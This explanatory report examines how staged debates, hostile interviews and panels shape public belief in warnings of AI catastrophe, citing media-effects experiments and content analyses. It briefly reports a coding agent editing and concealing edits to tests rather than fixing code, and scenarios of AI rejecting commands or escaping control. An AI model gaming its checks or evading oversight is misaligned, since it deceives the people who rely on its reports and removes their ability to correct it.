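# How Debate and Confrontation Formats Affect Public Belief in Warnings of AI Catastrophe

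## The warnings, the programmes and the beliefs being measured

Since 2023, some of the best-known people in artificial intelligence have publicly warned that the technology could cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human control. Much of the public hears these warnings on programmes, often ones where the host or another guest disputes them. There is little direct evidence of how these disputes affect audiences' beliefs about AI, so this report also relies on studies of climate change and the COVID-19 pandemic.

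In March 2026, the American Museum of Natural History held its annual Isaac Asimov Memorial Debate in New York, with six panellists and the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson as host. The panel included Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation that warns about advanced AI. Tyson asked him what "it" meant in the title of his book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares answered that "it" was superintelligence, AI better than the best humans at every mental task, and that companies were racing to build it. Tyson said, "Thanks for that happy thought, okay?" and turned to Cynthia Rush, a statistician at Columbia University, who said she didn't know if AI would kill us and that we might kill ourselves. Later Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, objected that Soares was making an enormous number of assumptions. Schmidt said that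 an AI system that cheats on a task will do all the steps if told to, and when Soares replied "Sometimes," Schmidt said, "It will, trust me."

Someone in the hall could have left more frightened, calmed by Schmidt's confidence, or sure only that the experts disagree. A study that measures one of these effects can easily miss the others.

### What the warnings claim, and who disputes them

Soares argues that modern AI can end up with drives nobody intended because developers train it, or in his word "grow" it, rather than write its behaviour line by line. His example was Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which sometimes edits the tests a program has to pass instead of fixing the program. When told to try again, it may edit them again and hide the change better. He thinks this fault is a nuisance in a weak system, but that in a system able to invent its own technology it would kill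 everyone as a side effect, out of indifference rather than malice. Keeping an AI's aims in step with human interests is called alignment, and Kaste (2025), reporting for the American broadcaster NPR, described safety researchers who think the methods behind ChatGPT have made it harder.

Other accounts put more weight on speed. On PBS News Hour's *AI researcher says companies are ignoring catastrophic risks* (2026), the reporter Amrith Ramkumar explained the fear of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems train themselves and grow powerful faster than anyone can predict. In the worst case, they learn to reject human commands, gain control of drones or robots, and find that they don't need people. Catastrophe could also come from AI that follows instructions. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) listed people using it to create biological or chemical weapons. Two guests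 debating "doom" may therefore have different events in mind.

Two documents did much to carry these claims to a general audience. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and places that risk beside pandemics and nuclear war. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, reported for the New York Times that more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers working in AI had signed it. They included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and two of the field's most honoured scientists, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The sentence gives no probability, date or mechanism, so people who put the risk at 1% and people who put it at 90% can both sign it. This suited the statement's purpose, which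 was to make such concerns easier to voice and to create common knowledge of how many experts take the most severe risks seriously.

The other landmark, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025), is far less cautious. This New York Times bestseller, written for general readers, argues that the race to superhuman AI leads to extinction. Yudkowsky and Soares say that sufficiently smart AIs will develop goals that conflict with ours, and that the resulting contest "wouldn't even be close". As the Publishers Weekly review noted, they are certain of the outcome but do not claim to know how it will happen.

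Most people who warn of AI catastrophe are not certain it will happen. They usually give a p(doom), the informal name for a person's estimate of the probability that AI causes a catastrophe on the scale of extinction. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, from September 2026, collected several: 10% to 20% from Hinton, as much as 20% from Elon Musk, and 25% from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. But Amodei's figure was for things going "really, really badly", which need not mean extinction. The median in a 2023 survey of AI researchers was 5%. The article also pointed out that 10% can be shorthand inside a laboratory for great uncertainty about something without precedent, while people outside hear it as they would hear an aircraft maker's head of safety giving one-in-ten odds of disaster.

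Critics dispute the warnings on different grounds. At the museum, Schmidt made the technical objections that the story depends on discoveries nobody has made, that current systems do not set their own objectives, and that humanity could still regulate if AI began to improve itself. Latanya Sweeney, a Harvard professor on the same panel, did not deny the long-run danger but wanted to talk about the harms AI is doing now. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) would also rather see attention go to how companies and institutions use AI today. They reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found bold claims with little support, speculative calculations, and definitions that treat AI as a kind of person. Their criticism of the papers may well be fair, but it weakens the warnings less than it seems to, because much of the warners' case is in books and blog posts, which the review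 deliberately excluded. Bareis and his co-authors also accept that nobody can prove or disprove these futures.

Other critics question the motives behind the warnings. The computer scientist Cal Newport told PBS in June 2026 that AI companies should stop "doom trolling", his term for their warnings that their own products could be catastrophic. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, has called such warnings regulatory capture, meaning an attempt by companies to shape the rules that will bind them. This kind of objection can persuade an audience without addressing how likely extinction is.

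### Formats

An adversarial format is a programme or news item built around a clash. Four kinds matter here.

A staged debate has a motion, two sides and usually a vote. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) asked its audience whether AI research and development poses an existential threat. Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark spoke for the motion, and the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell spoke against. In this format the side that gains votes wins, and the sceptics won with a swing of three percentage points. About two-thirds of the audience had supported the motion at the start, so the sceptics were still in the minority at the end.

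In a two-guest news segment, a presenter splits a few minutes roughly equally between two people with opposite views. An edited report can produce a similar contrast without the guests meeting. For CBS News' *AI risks* (2026), correspondent David Pogue talked with three experts about the dangers and then asked a fourth, Andrew Ng, whether to take the warnings seriously.

A panel or talk show has more voices and looser rules, and its guests may discuss someone else's warning rather than deliver their own. The regular panel of the Fox News programme *Outnumbered* discussed a former Anthropic researcher's warning in *Ex-Anthropic researcher warns AI could become a ‘super weapon’*. The museum evening was also a panel, despite its name. It had six panellists and no motion to decide, and only one panellist had come to argue that superintelligence would kill everyone.

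In a hostile interview, the interviewer is the opponent. In a mild example from the podcast One Decision, the host introduced Eliezer Yudkowsky, Soares's co-author, by telling listeners that her co-host, the former British spymaster Sir Richard Dearlove, disagreed with almost everything Yudkowsky would say.

Two other formats serve as contrasts. In a sympathetic single-guest interview, the host helps the guest to explain. On WNYC's *Warnings From an AI Doomsayer*, a New York radio item, the host opened by asking Soares if he minded being called a doomer, and he replied by separating "the doom bringers from the people pointing out the doom". Sceptics get this treatment too, as when PBS interviewed Newport alone. In a documentary, the maker records people separately and then decides how long each one speaks and in what order. Opponents may appear in it, but they cannot interrupt each other.

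Long podcasts and online videos can carry different formats, so it makes more sense to class each episode by what happens in it. Shapira (2026) defended the claim that AI will probably end humanity against one challenger after another on his online show *Doom Debates*, while the audience voted on when to change challenger. That is a staged debate, though the vote reflected the audience's patience with each challenger more than its beliefs about AI. Undark's *Will Artificial Intelligence Kill Us All?* (2024) had two guests who disagreed, a former OpenAI forecaster and a Princeton computer scientist, but it was not confrontational, because its hosts looked for common ground and said they did not want to "both-sides" the issue. Online programmes could also affect belief differently from television, because they give guests time to finish an argument, their listeners have usually chosen the subject,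 and other people can cut them into clips that contain only the quarrel.

### Five outcomes

"Did the programme convince people?" is too vague a question to test. Studies and polls measure at least five separate things.

Perceived consensus is how much agreement a person thinks there is among experts. It can differ from the person's own estimate of the risk, since someone can believe that most experts are worried and still think them wrong. Worry is a feeling, and two people who both put the risk at 10% may worry to very different degrees. Trust in the speaker covers honesty as well as competence. Fox News Radio's *Will Cain Show* raised the question of honesty in the title of a 2026 episode, *They Say AI Could Destroy Humanity. Are They Lying?*, and asked in the episode's description whether the industry's warnings were a coordinated effort to consolidate control.

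Salience is how high an issue ranks among the things a person cares about or votes on. Survey results often look like evidence of salience when they only show agreement. Several surveys have asked people whether they agree with the Center for AI Safety's statement, and in a July 2023 poll 70% of American voters did. But respondents can agree that something should be "a global priority" without ranking it above rents or hospitals.

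These beliefs can diverge, as they might for a hypothetical viewer named Ruth. She has heard of the 2023 statement and assumes that most AI scientists are concerned. She watches an eight-minute segment in which a researcher vividly describes how an AI might escape control. The other guest, a professor, calls this science fiction and mentions that the researcher owns shares in an AI company.

| Outcome | Question to Ruth | Before | After |
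| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Perceived consensus | What share of AI experts think extinction is a real possibility? | 70% | 50% |
| Own estimate | How likely is AI to cause human extinction? | 10% | 10% |
| Worry | How worried are you, from 0 to 10? | 2 | 6 |
| Trust in the speaker | How far do you trust researchers who give these warnings, from 0 to 10? | 7 | 4 |
| Salience | Where does AI rank among the issues that decide your vote? | 9th | 9th |

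A pollster who asked Ruth only about worry would conclude that the warning had worked. One who asked only about experts or trust would conclude that it had backfired, and one who asked for her own estimate would find no effect.

### False balance, framing and the kinds of evidence

The fall in Ruth's first row is the effect that critics of two-sided coverage fear most. False balance means giving opposed views similar weight when expert opinion or evidence strongly favours one of them. A debate with one guest on each side is not false balance if the field really is split, so counting the guests on each side is not enough to detect it. Balance is even harder to judge on AI, because a debate between someone certain of extinction and someone who dismisses it may leave out the typical researcher's view altogether.

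Framing is the choice of which aspects of an issue a report emphasises, such as conflict, danger or economic gain. It can change even when the balance of guests stays the same. Within one week of September 2026, PBS News Hour presented the warnings from inside the AI industry as a story about companies ignoring a danger, while Fox News Radio presented them as a story about whether the people giving them were lying.

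Researchers use four main methods, which differ in what they can show about cause. A content analysis applies fixed rules to a sample of news items to count features such as how many quote a sceptic, but it cannot show how viewers responded. A randomised experiment assigns people by chance to see different versions of an item, so a difference in their later answers must come from the item or from chance, and researchers can estimate how much chance could plausibly explain. This gives the best evidence about cause, though watching a clip at a researcher's request differs from watching television at home. A before-and-after survey asks an audience the same questions on either side of an event, usually without a comparison group. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, did this at a Harvard talk where Soares was also the speaker. About 180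 people came, 89 answered both times, and their average estimate of the risk rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The event is the likeliest reason for so quick a change, but some people may have given the answer they thought was expected, and people who chose to attend are a poor guide to how others would respond. A poll trend comes from asking fresh samples of the public the same question over months or years. It can show that opinion in a country has changed, but the reason is much harder to establish. If American worry about AI rose during the autumn of 2026, the cause might have been the televised arguments, the AI agents that had broken into the company Hugging Face in July, or jobs and power bills.

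## Why programmes stage confrontation, and what hostility does to trust

Journalists decide whether an argument about AI is news, and producers find people to argue it in front of an audience. Both have reasons to prefer conflict, and few of those reasons concern AI. The research on how conflict affects viewers also comes from other subjects, mostly American politics, vaccination, genetically modified food and climate change, so applying it to warnings of AI catastrophe takes some guesswork.

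### What makes a dispute newsworthy

Journalists pick stories partly by news values, their rules of thumb for judging which events are worth reporting. They look for novelty and drama, and a quarrel offers both. A researcher who repeats last year's warning gives a reporter nothing new to write about. If a famous professor then calls her a fantasist, the reporter has a story, even though the risk hasn't changed.

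In the online experiment reported in *When quotes matter* (2014), science communicators judged a press release about climate science more newsworthy when it quoted an outside expert who introduced controversy. Television producers might be more drawn to controversy than science communicators are, so it may count for even more in a newsroom.

The political scientist Eric Merkley, in *When experts talk, does anyone listen?* (2019), used automated and manual analysis to study more than 280,000 news stories on ten issues where experts widely agree. The stories mostly leaned towards the experts' position. They only occasionally quoted a contrarian, meaning a speaker who rejects a position that the large majority of relevant experts hold, so few of them could have been sham debates between experts and cranks. But reporters very rarely mentioned that the experts agreed, and when they did, they usually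 placed it among claims and counter-claims by politicians from opposing camps. Someone could therefore follow an issue for years and learn which party favoured what without learning where the experts stood.

Merkley chose issues on which experts largely agree, and it is doubtful that AI catastrophe is one of them. His result about politicians may still apply to AI. When David Sacks, as an adviser to the president, calls the warnings regulatory capture, a reporter can cover them as a fight between Washington and the AI companies without asking what researchers think.

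### Booking the guests

Suppose a producer has eight minutes for AI risk, and the presenter uses two of them. Each of two guests then gets three minutes, or perhaps four answers of 45 seconds. A guest who thinks AI will kill everyone can say so in the first answer, and so can a guest who thinks the idea is science fiction. A third candidate who puts the risk at 5%, considers that estimate uncertain, and wants to separate extinction from lesser disasters would not reach a conclusion in her first answer.

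A researcher who puts the chance of AI catastrophe at 5% is hard to cast, because she would be the sceptic in a debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky and the doomer in one with Yann LeCun. Since 5% was the median answer in the 2023 survey of AI researchers, producers who want a clash will have the most trouble placing the guest whose view is most typical. A formal motion makes this harder still. The Munk debate needed four people willing to argue yes or no to a single question about existential threat.

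Inviting opponents also helps the presenter, who usually can't judge which of two AI researchers is right. With both in the studio, the presenter can let them check each other's claims, and can point out that both sides were invited if anyone complains of bias. Producers have good reason to invite back a guest who was lively last time, because an untried guest is a risk on live television. These explanations are inferences from the constraints of the job, as there is very little systematic evidence on how programmes choose their AI guests.

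Producers may be wrong to think that hedging loses an audience. According to *Influence of Enthusiastic Language on the Credibility of Health Information*, the psychologists Mayweg-Paus and Jucks found that readers accepted an online health article more readily, and thought about it in more depth, when it used tentative wording such as "is presumably similar" in place of "is similar". But those readers weren't comparing the article with a confident opponent's claims, as television viewers usually are when a guest hedges.

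### Ratings, clips and recommendations

Competition for viewers has pushed political programmes towards heated argument for decades, as the political scientist Diana Mutz and the communication researcher Byron Reeves noted in *The New Videomalaise* (2005). They added that cameras close in on the faces as a televised argument intensifies. They showed people a political talk show in which two actors made the same arguments either politely or rudely. Viewers rated the two versions equally informative, but they found the rude one much more entertaining and were keener to watch the programme again. In the same or very similar experiments, rudeness on screen did not lower people's opinion of the news media, so a broadcaster may attract more interest without much damage to its own standing.

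*The Outrage Industry* (2014), by the Tufts University social scientists Jeffrey Berry and Sarah Sobieraj, describes the commercial extreme of confrontational media. It covers American cable shows, talk radio and blogs that set out to provoke anger, fear or indignation, often by mocking opponents or exaggerating their views. Berry and Sobieraj argue that these programmes spread because deregulation and new technology broke up the mass audience, which let hosts make money from a small, loyal following without worrying about offending everyone else. Outrage programmes usually have one host and a like-minded audience, so the AI formats they most resemble are the hostile interview and the panel that scrutinises an absent person's warning, neither of which needs two evenly matched guests.

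Online, viewers help distribute programmes by sharing clips. Mutz found in *In-Your-Face Politics* that incivility and close-up camera work encourage people to pay attention to political programmes, remember their content and relay it to others. A video platform that ranks clips by viewing time and shares will therefore tend to promote quarrels, even if nobody at the company wants them. From the museum debate, a clip-maker would choose Neil deGrasse Tyson's "happy thought" or Eric Schmidt's "trust me", which each work in ten seconds, over Nate Soares's account of why a programming agent hides its edits to a test, which needs longer.

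There is much less evidence on podcasts and long online video than on television. A guest with two hours has time to qualify their claims. But new listeners often first come across an episode through its title and a clip, and the host has as much reason as any television producer to emphasise conflict in both.

### The same argument, polite and rude

For their talk show, *Indiana Week in Review*, Mutz and Reeves hired actors to play Bob Lindzey and Neil Scott, two candidates for Congress. The actors argued about topics such as free trade and taxes on internet sales, reading from a teleprompter to keep the arguments the same in a civil and an uncivil version. In the civil version, each man waited for the other to finish and said things like "I don't disagree with all of your points, Bob, but...". In the uncivil version, they interrupted, raised their voices, rolled their eyes and added remarks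 like "You're really missing the point here Neil". Viewers rated the candidates' political positions the same in both versions, which suggests that only the manners had changed.

In the first experiment, 67 people, mostly students, watched 20 minutes of one version or the other. Afterwards, those who had seen the rude version had less trust in politicians, Congress and the American system of government. The difference in manners accounted for about 14% of the variation in trust in politicians, 8% for Congress and 5% for the system. These are large effects for a 20-minute argument about trade, though the sample was small.

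In Mutz and Reeves's second experiment, the rude version lowered trust, but the polite version did little or nothing to raise it. The experiment had 155 participants and included a comparison group who watched a video about shooting free throws in basketball. On a combined index of trust centred on zero, the group who saw the rude version averaged −0.25, the basketball group 0.08 and the group who saw the polite version 0.19. The gap between the polite and basketball groups could not be distinguished from chance.

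After the rude version, viewers had less trust in politicians in general and in Congress, where neither Bob nor Neil had ever served. They did not consistently think less of the two men, and they were no more likely to think that politicians bicker too much or that open debate is unimportant. If debates about AI have the same effect, a shouting match could leave both guests' reputations more or less intact but reduce trust in AI experts as a group, or in the companies and regulators who are supposed to keep the technology under control.

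Nobody seems to have tested whether hostile debates about AI reduce trust, and it is not obvious how a loss of trust would affect belief in a catastrophe warning. People who lose trust in AI experts may dismiss the warning, but people who lose trust in AI companies and governments may find it easier to believe that these institutions will lose control of what they build.

Mutz and Reeves think people react instinctively to rudeness on a screen, as if it were happening in the room. To test this, they attached electrodes to the hands of 16 people, who each watched polite and rude exchanges. Skin conductance, a standard measure of emotional arousal, was higher during the rude ones. In the first experiment, the people who lost the most trust were those who avoid arguments in their own lives, which fits this explanation. People who rather enjoy arguing were slightly more trusting after the rude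 version than after the polite one.

When interviewers telephoned participants from the second experiment about a month later, the groups no longer differed. Mutz and Reeves suggest that people who watch hostile exchanges every night may never have time to recover. That is plausible, but a study of one 20-minute programme can't establish it. They also expected stronger reactions to more emotional subjects than internet taxes, and thought politicians whom viewers already felt strongly about might provoke stronger reactions too.

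Mutz (2007), in *Effects of "In-Your-Face" Television Discourse on Perceptions of a Legitimate Opposition*, later varied the camera distance as well as the candidates' politeness. Some adults saw the candidates in tight close-up and others saw the same exchange from further back. Viewers remembered the exchanges best when they were both rude and in close-up, according to the university's own summary, Penn Today's *University of Pennsylvania Professor Measures 'In Your Face' Television Debates' Effect*. But these exchanges also made viewers more inclined to see the opposing side's views as illegitimate, meaning that the views had no understandable basis. When the candidates expressed the same views politely, viewers considered those views more legitimate than before.

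A hostile exchange can therefore make people remember an argument better but respect it less. By analogy, a viewer who already finds talk of extinction absurd could come away from a heated segment able to repeat the warning accurately but more convinced that only a crank would give it.

### Scientists who lose their temper

People are used to politicians fighting, but they may hold scientists to a different standard, so a scientist may lose more trust by being rude. Researchers on this question usually study an aggressive style, which *Call them COVIDiots* (2021) defines as one that combines intense language with disrespect and an attack on a person or group.

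Studies mostly find that people think less of a speaker who is aggressive. *Hot topics in science communication* (König and Jucks, 2019) found that aggressive language in a scientific debate made the speaker seem less trustworthy and the information less credible. *Does being a jerk work?* (Yuan, Besley and Lou, 2018) reports two studies of aggressive writing on science blogs. They examined whether readers liked the scientist and would forward the post, and whether any effect could be explained by how aggressive the writing seemed or how far it broke with readers' expectations. *Talking aggressively about GMOs?* (Yuan and Besley, 2018) tested aggressive writing about genetically modified food in two experiments, with 229 and 268 people. In both, readers of the aggressive version thought less of the message and liked the scientist less.

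Aggression may also provoke resistance. Yuan's *It's Global Warming, Stupid*, an experiment with 423 people, found that more aggressive writing about climate change was more likely to trigger reactance, the urge to push back against someone who seems to be telling you what to think.

Even jokes can come across as aggressive. In *Examining the Use of Aggressive Satirical Humor on Perceptions of Trustworthiness*, Yeo, Freiling and colleagues (2025) played 723 people an audio clip of a scientist talking about renewable energy with gentle satire, harsh satire or no satire. People who heard satire perceived more aggression, and those who perceived more aggression trusted the scientist less. This is among the more relevant evidence for podcasts, but the link between perceived aggression and trust is a correlation. People who already distrusted the scientist may have heard the jokes as nastier.

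The best evidence on whether people believe a rude scientist less comes from *Hostility has a trivial effect on persuasiveness of rebutting science denialism* (Schmid and Werner, 2023), which reports four experiments with 3,226 Americans. Participants read an invented social media exchange in which one person spread misinformation about a vaccine or, in the last experiment, genetically modified food. In most versions, a second person rebutted it. The hostile versions added swear words, insults and capital letters. Participants judged the hostile messages far less polite and also less competent.

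The tone of a rebuttal hardly affected participants' opinions. Psychologists often express such differences as Cohen's *d*, the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. In Schmid and Werner's third experiment, which had 1,200 participants, a polite rebuttal raised people's intention to get vaccinated by 0.37 compared with no rebuttal. A hostile rebuttal raised it by 0.31, so it still worked better than silence. The first experiment had found that hostility made a somewhat bigger difference, about 0.2 in favour of politeness. But across the experiments, most of the average differences due to tone were below 0.2, which Schmid and Werner had set as the smallest difference worth caring about.

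Schmid and Werner also varied the other side's tone, which matters for AI because the rude person is often the one dismissing the warning. Hostile misinformation was as persuasive as polite misinformation in the first experiment, but slightly less persuasive in the third, by 0.15 for intentions and 0.22 for attitudes. So sneering at a catastrophe warning might make a sceptic slightly less persuasive, but it probably wouldn't lose them the argument.

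These findings don't really contradict the earlier ones, since a reader can find someone unpleasant and foolish and still accept their point about vaccines. I am more reluctant to assume the same of warnings about AI.

Someone rebutting a claim about vaccines can cite trial results, but a viewer judging whether a future AI system will escape control has little to go on except the speaker. The exchanges were also written. Mutz and Reeves argued that a transcript of their talk show would lose much of its incivility without the sneers and head-shaking. Experiments on text may therefore understate the effect of televised hostility.

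### Attacks on a speaker's motives

A calmer opponent can attack a guest without insulting her, by asking who pays her. *The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims promoted by scientists* (Barnes, Johnston and colleagues, 2018) compared this line of attack with others in two experiments, one with 439 American students and one with 199 adults from across the country.

Participants read claims credited to named researchers, on subjects that were invented or too obscure for them to have opinions about. One claim was that a chemical in a foot powder lowers the risk of some cancers. Some people saw the claim alone. Others also read that the study had no control group, that the researcher had been a paid consultant to the powder's maker for over eight years, or that many colleagues thought he was sloppy. Everyone then rated the claim on a six-point scale. The table shows how much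 lower the average rating was than among people who saw the claim alone, with Cohen's *d* in brackets.

| Attack | Students | Adults |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flaw in the study | 0.63 (0.44) | 0.57 (0.39) |
| Faked data in this study | 0.70 (0.51) | 0.67 (0.50) |
| Faked data in an earlier study | 0.79 (0.58) | 0.93 (0.65) |
| Conflict of interest | 0.59 (0.41) | 0.83 (0.58) |
| Degree from a university with low standards | 0.07 (0.05) | 0.07 (0.06) |
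| Reputation for sloppy work | 0.15 (0.11) | 0.12 (0.08) |

The conflict of interest hurt the claim about as much as a flaw in the research did, while the two attacks on competence had no reliable effect. Barnes and colleagues had expected attacks on the evidence to do the most damage. They suggest that people care more about a scientist's honesty and goodwill than about ability. Participants had reason to consider the payment, but they gave a consultancy about as much weight as a missing control group, which is stronger evidence that a claim is false.

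Van Antwerpen, Green and colleagues (2025) tested whether people discount criticism from someone with something to gain. In *The impacts of expertise, conflict, and scientific literacy on trust and belief*, they gave people 16 very short news articles in which one expert reported a finding and another called it debatable. In half of the articles, the critic had a vested interest, such as a job with a company that makes weight-loss pills. A group of 105 students believed the original finding a little more when the critic had such an interest (*d* = 0.21). An international online sample of 110 and an Australian sample of 105 showed no detectable difference.

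The Australians trusted a critic with a vested interest less, with an average rating of 3.96 out of 10 compared with 4.95 for a critic without one (*d* = 0.40), but they did not give the original finding more credit as a result. They had also noticed vested interests less reliably than they noticed whether the critic worked in the right field, and the critic's field made a difference in all three samples. Every article contained a critic, so the experiments can't show how much the disagreement itself reduced belief.

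The two studies suggest that the effect of mentioning a conflict of interest depends on when it is mentioned and whose it is. People believe a claim less when a presenter mentions that the person making it has a stake in the matter. When the presenter mentions the critic's stake instead, people trust the critic less, but their belief in the claim may not recover. The comparison is loose because Barnes and colleagues stated the conflict in its own sentence, while van Antwerpen and colleagues mostly left readers to infer it from an affiliation.

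### When both sides stand accused

In arguments about AI, almost everyone can be accused of self-interest. Cal Newport uses the phrase "doom trolling" to accuse companies of warning about their own products in bad faith, and an executive who says that AI is safe has profits to protect. None of the experiments above concerned AI, and none had two speakers accuse each other of being bought.

The charge of self-interest fits people who reassure better than people who warn. In the foot-powder example, readers could see at once that the researcher's claim helped the company that paid him. A reassuring AI executive is in the same position. An employee who says that her company's product could kill everyone appears to be speaking against her interest, so a critic has to explain how the warning helps the company, perhaps by advertising how powerful the product is or by bringing in rules that small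 competitors can't afford to follow. Viewers who don't accept that explanation may even trust her more. Attacks on motive should therefore do more damage to people who reassure than to people who warn, but this is only a prediction.

The charge of self-interest fits people outside the industry even less well. Soares runs a nonprofit and sells no AI, though a hostile interviewer could point out that he sells a book about the danger. An audience may not keep track of who works in the industry. Company heads and academics both signed the 2023 extinction statement, which makes it easy to present all the signatories as one self-interested group.

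In a survey of more than 3,600 Americans, Merkley found that people who generally distrusted intellectuals were less persuaded by messages about expert agreement, particularly after encountering rhetoric attacking elites. A host who introduces AI researchers as Silicon Valley elites may make the statement less persuasive to those viewers before anyone has discussed the risk.

An optimistic tone can also raise suspicion. In *Effects of Positive Language and Profession on Trustworthiness and Credibility*, readers of an online health forum thought an author who used positive language was more manipulative and less sincere than one who wrote neutrally, and they found the health claims less credible. Labels may have less effect than expected. In the same experiment, calling the author a lobbyist instead of a scientist made no significant difference, perhaps because the label took up only one sentence.

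Attacks on a warner's competence, such as calling them sloppy, may have little effect if the results on obscure science carry over. Showing that a critic works in the wrong field could have more, since van Antwerpen and colleagues found that this had a large effect on trust in the critic (*d* = 0.93). But people disagree about which field is the right one for AI catastrophe. Machine learning, computer security and philosophy all have some claim, and most viewers may rely on the caption under a guest's name to decide whether the guest is qualified.

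If viewers believe both accusations, the guest who wanted them to stop worrying may benefit. Viewers who discount both speakers fall back on what they thought before, and for many people that is a vague expectation that life will carry on.

### The viewers that conflict brings in

Most of these experiments compare a rude exchange with a polite one. But without a rude programme about AI, many people would realistically watch something closer to the basketball video, and nothing about AI. In her book, Mutz argues that incivility may even be necessary when so much else competes for people's attention, despite the harm she found in her own experiments.

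The evidence for this defence is decent but limited. Rude exchanges were more arousing and entertaining than polite ones, and viewers wanted to see more of them and remembered them better when they were shown in close-up. However, Mutz and Reeves's participants sat alone in a room with a television that the researchers controlled. They said in a questionnaire that they wanted to watch more, but that doesn't show they would choose an argument about superintelligence over a film.

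The effect on trust also depends on who chooses to watch. As the political science site Good Authority pointed out, people often choose to watch uncivil programmes, and those who do may not be very sensitive to incivility. In the first talk-show experiment, people who didn't mind conflict lost no trust. So regular viewers of a combative show may lose little trust, while people who hate arguments switch off and miss the warning. Clips that play automatically in a feed are different because, like the laboratory experiment, they reach people who didn't choose to watch them.

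In Schmid and Werner's third experiment, a hostile rebuttal kept about four-fifths of the benefit of a polite one. If the same held for catastrophe warnings on television, a hostile warner would need about a quarter more viewers than a calm one to have the same total effect. A heated argument might well attract that many. This rough estimate leaves out what viewers would think of the warner afterwards, and in those experiments hostility damaged a speaker's apparent competence more consistently than it weakened the argument.

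## What content analyses find in coverage of AI risk

Content analyses find that most news stories about AI do not mention human extinction. These studies are about AI, unlike the experiments on hostility. But nearly all of them analyze written news, so they give little idea of what television, radio and podcast audiences hear.

### How much of it concerns catastrophe

Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, made what is probably the largest count. They collected 42,853 English-language articles on AI that news sites in 27 countries published between January 2022 and October 2024. A language model, GPT-4o, picked out the 16,312 that reported some harm from AI and sorted the harms into categories, which two of the researchers had first worked out by hand on a sample of 1,060. Existential risk, which included extinction and loss of control over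 AI, appeared in 7.2% of the articles about harm. Four kinds of risk were more common:

- societal risks, such as job losses and political deception (50.6%)
- legal and rights-related risks, such as privacy violations and discrimination (32.9%)
- cognitive risks, such as relying too much on AI (14.2%)
- unsafe content, such as child abuse images (8.3%)

Only environmental risk was rarer, at 1.9%.

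Existential risk appears in 7.2% of the articles that report harm, which is just under 3% of all the AI articles in the sample. GPT-4o made many mistakes in classifying the articles. The researchers dropped six other categories because it recognised them too poorly, but kept existential risk because it found at least 70% of the cases that human coders had found. Even if it missed half of the articles on existential risk, the true share would be below 6% of AI coverage.

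That sample includes few newspapers with paywalls. *Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) covers three: the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal. Three graduate students coded 40 features of 208 articles about AI from July 2021 to June 2022. Nine percent of the articles mentioned an unforeseen risk or a runaway technology, and only a few mentioned a threat to humanity's existence. The most common complaint, found in 53% of the articles, was that AI did not work very well.

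Opinion pages may devote more space to catastrophe. For *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024), Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues searched leading Swedish newspapers from 2000 to October 2023 and found 74 opinion articles that were really about AI. Three researchers read them and judged that 11 (15%) focused mainly on long-term risk, which also included hypothetical dangers short of extinction. Another 31 dealt with short-term risks and 32 with none. One mathematician wrote four of the 11, so a single persistent author can noticeably change the share of such articles on a small country's opinion pages.

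The share also varies with outlets' politics. In the 27-country sample, existential risk appeared in 9.1% of right-leaning outlets' articles about harm and 6.8% of left-leaning outlets'. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), by the same team, examines political differences more closely and covers the United States, the United Kingdom, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. It uses the same period and much the same method, so it is not really independent confirmation. GPT-4o sorted the harms in 12,385 articles into seven preset categories, none specifically for extinction.

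The category closest to AI catastrophe, on the safety, failures and limitations of AI systems, appeared in 20% of the American articles. That figure is not the share of articles about catastrophe, because the category also includes topics such as chatbots with weak safeguards. Within the category, left-leaning American outlets wrote about unreliable products, while right-leaning ones concentrated on mass harm, extinction and loss of control.

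About 43% of right-leaning outlets' articles about harm dealt with misuse, including fears that the government would "make AI woke". Catastrophe was not their main worry. *Woke AI is a big threat to free speech* (Hansen, 2026) likewise found that Fox News mainly presents AI risk as a threat from China, overreach by the left, and something for individuals to manage.

### Who gets quoted

Reporters supply most of the interpretation in AI news. For *Voices and media frames in the public debate on artificial intelligence* (Zai, Rohrbach and Hänggli Fricker, 2025), eleven coders read 1,588 articles and recorded every interpretation of AI, who offered it and, where possible, whether it favoured the technology. The articles appeared between November 2020 and November 2022 in one quality newspaper and one tabloid from each of the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Switzerland.

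Journalists supplied 62.6% of the interpretations in their own voice. Business people supplied 13.4%, scientists 11.5%, experts from outside science 6.3% and politicians 3.2%. Most speakers who took a side were favourable to AI. Campaigners, citizens and experts from outside science were the most pessimistic about its ultimate effects, and they received little space.

Nielsen, in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, describes a 2018 study at the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre in Oxford. It found that nearly 60% of British articles on AI were tied to industry products, initiatives or announcements, and that a third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities.

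An article's tone correlates with its choice of sources. Vicsek and colleagues checked whether the people quoted had a stake in the AI product under discussion, and they counted university researchers developing the product as having one. Of the articles that quoted only people with a stake, 71% mainly stressed benefits, compared with 12% of those that quoted nobody with a stake. The sources may not have caused the difference in tone, since a reporter planning a critical article will look for critics. Activists appeared in only eight of the 208 articles.

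These counts of speakers all end before ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022, when a business source was usually promoting AI. Since the extinction statement of May 2023, an AI executive may instead be warning about it. A study that recorded only speakers' employers would group executives who give warnings with people who promote AI.

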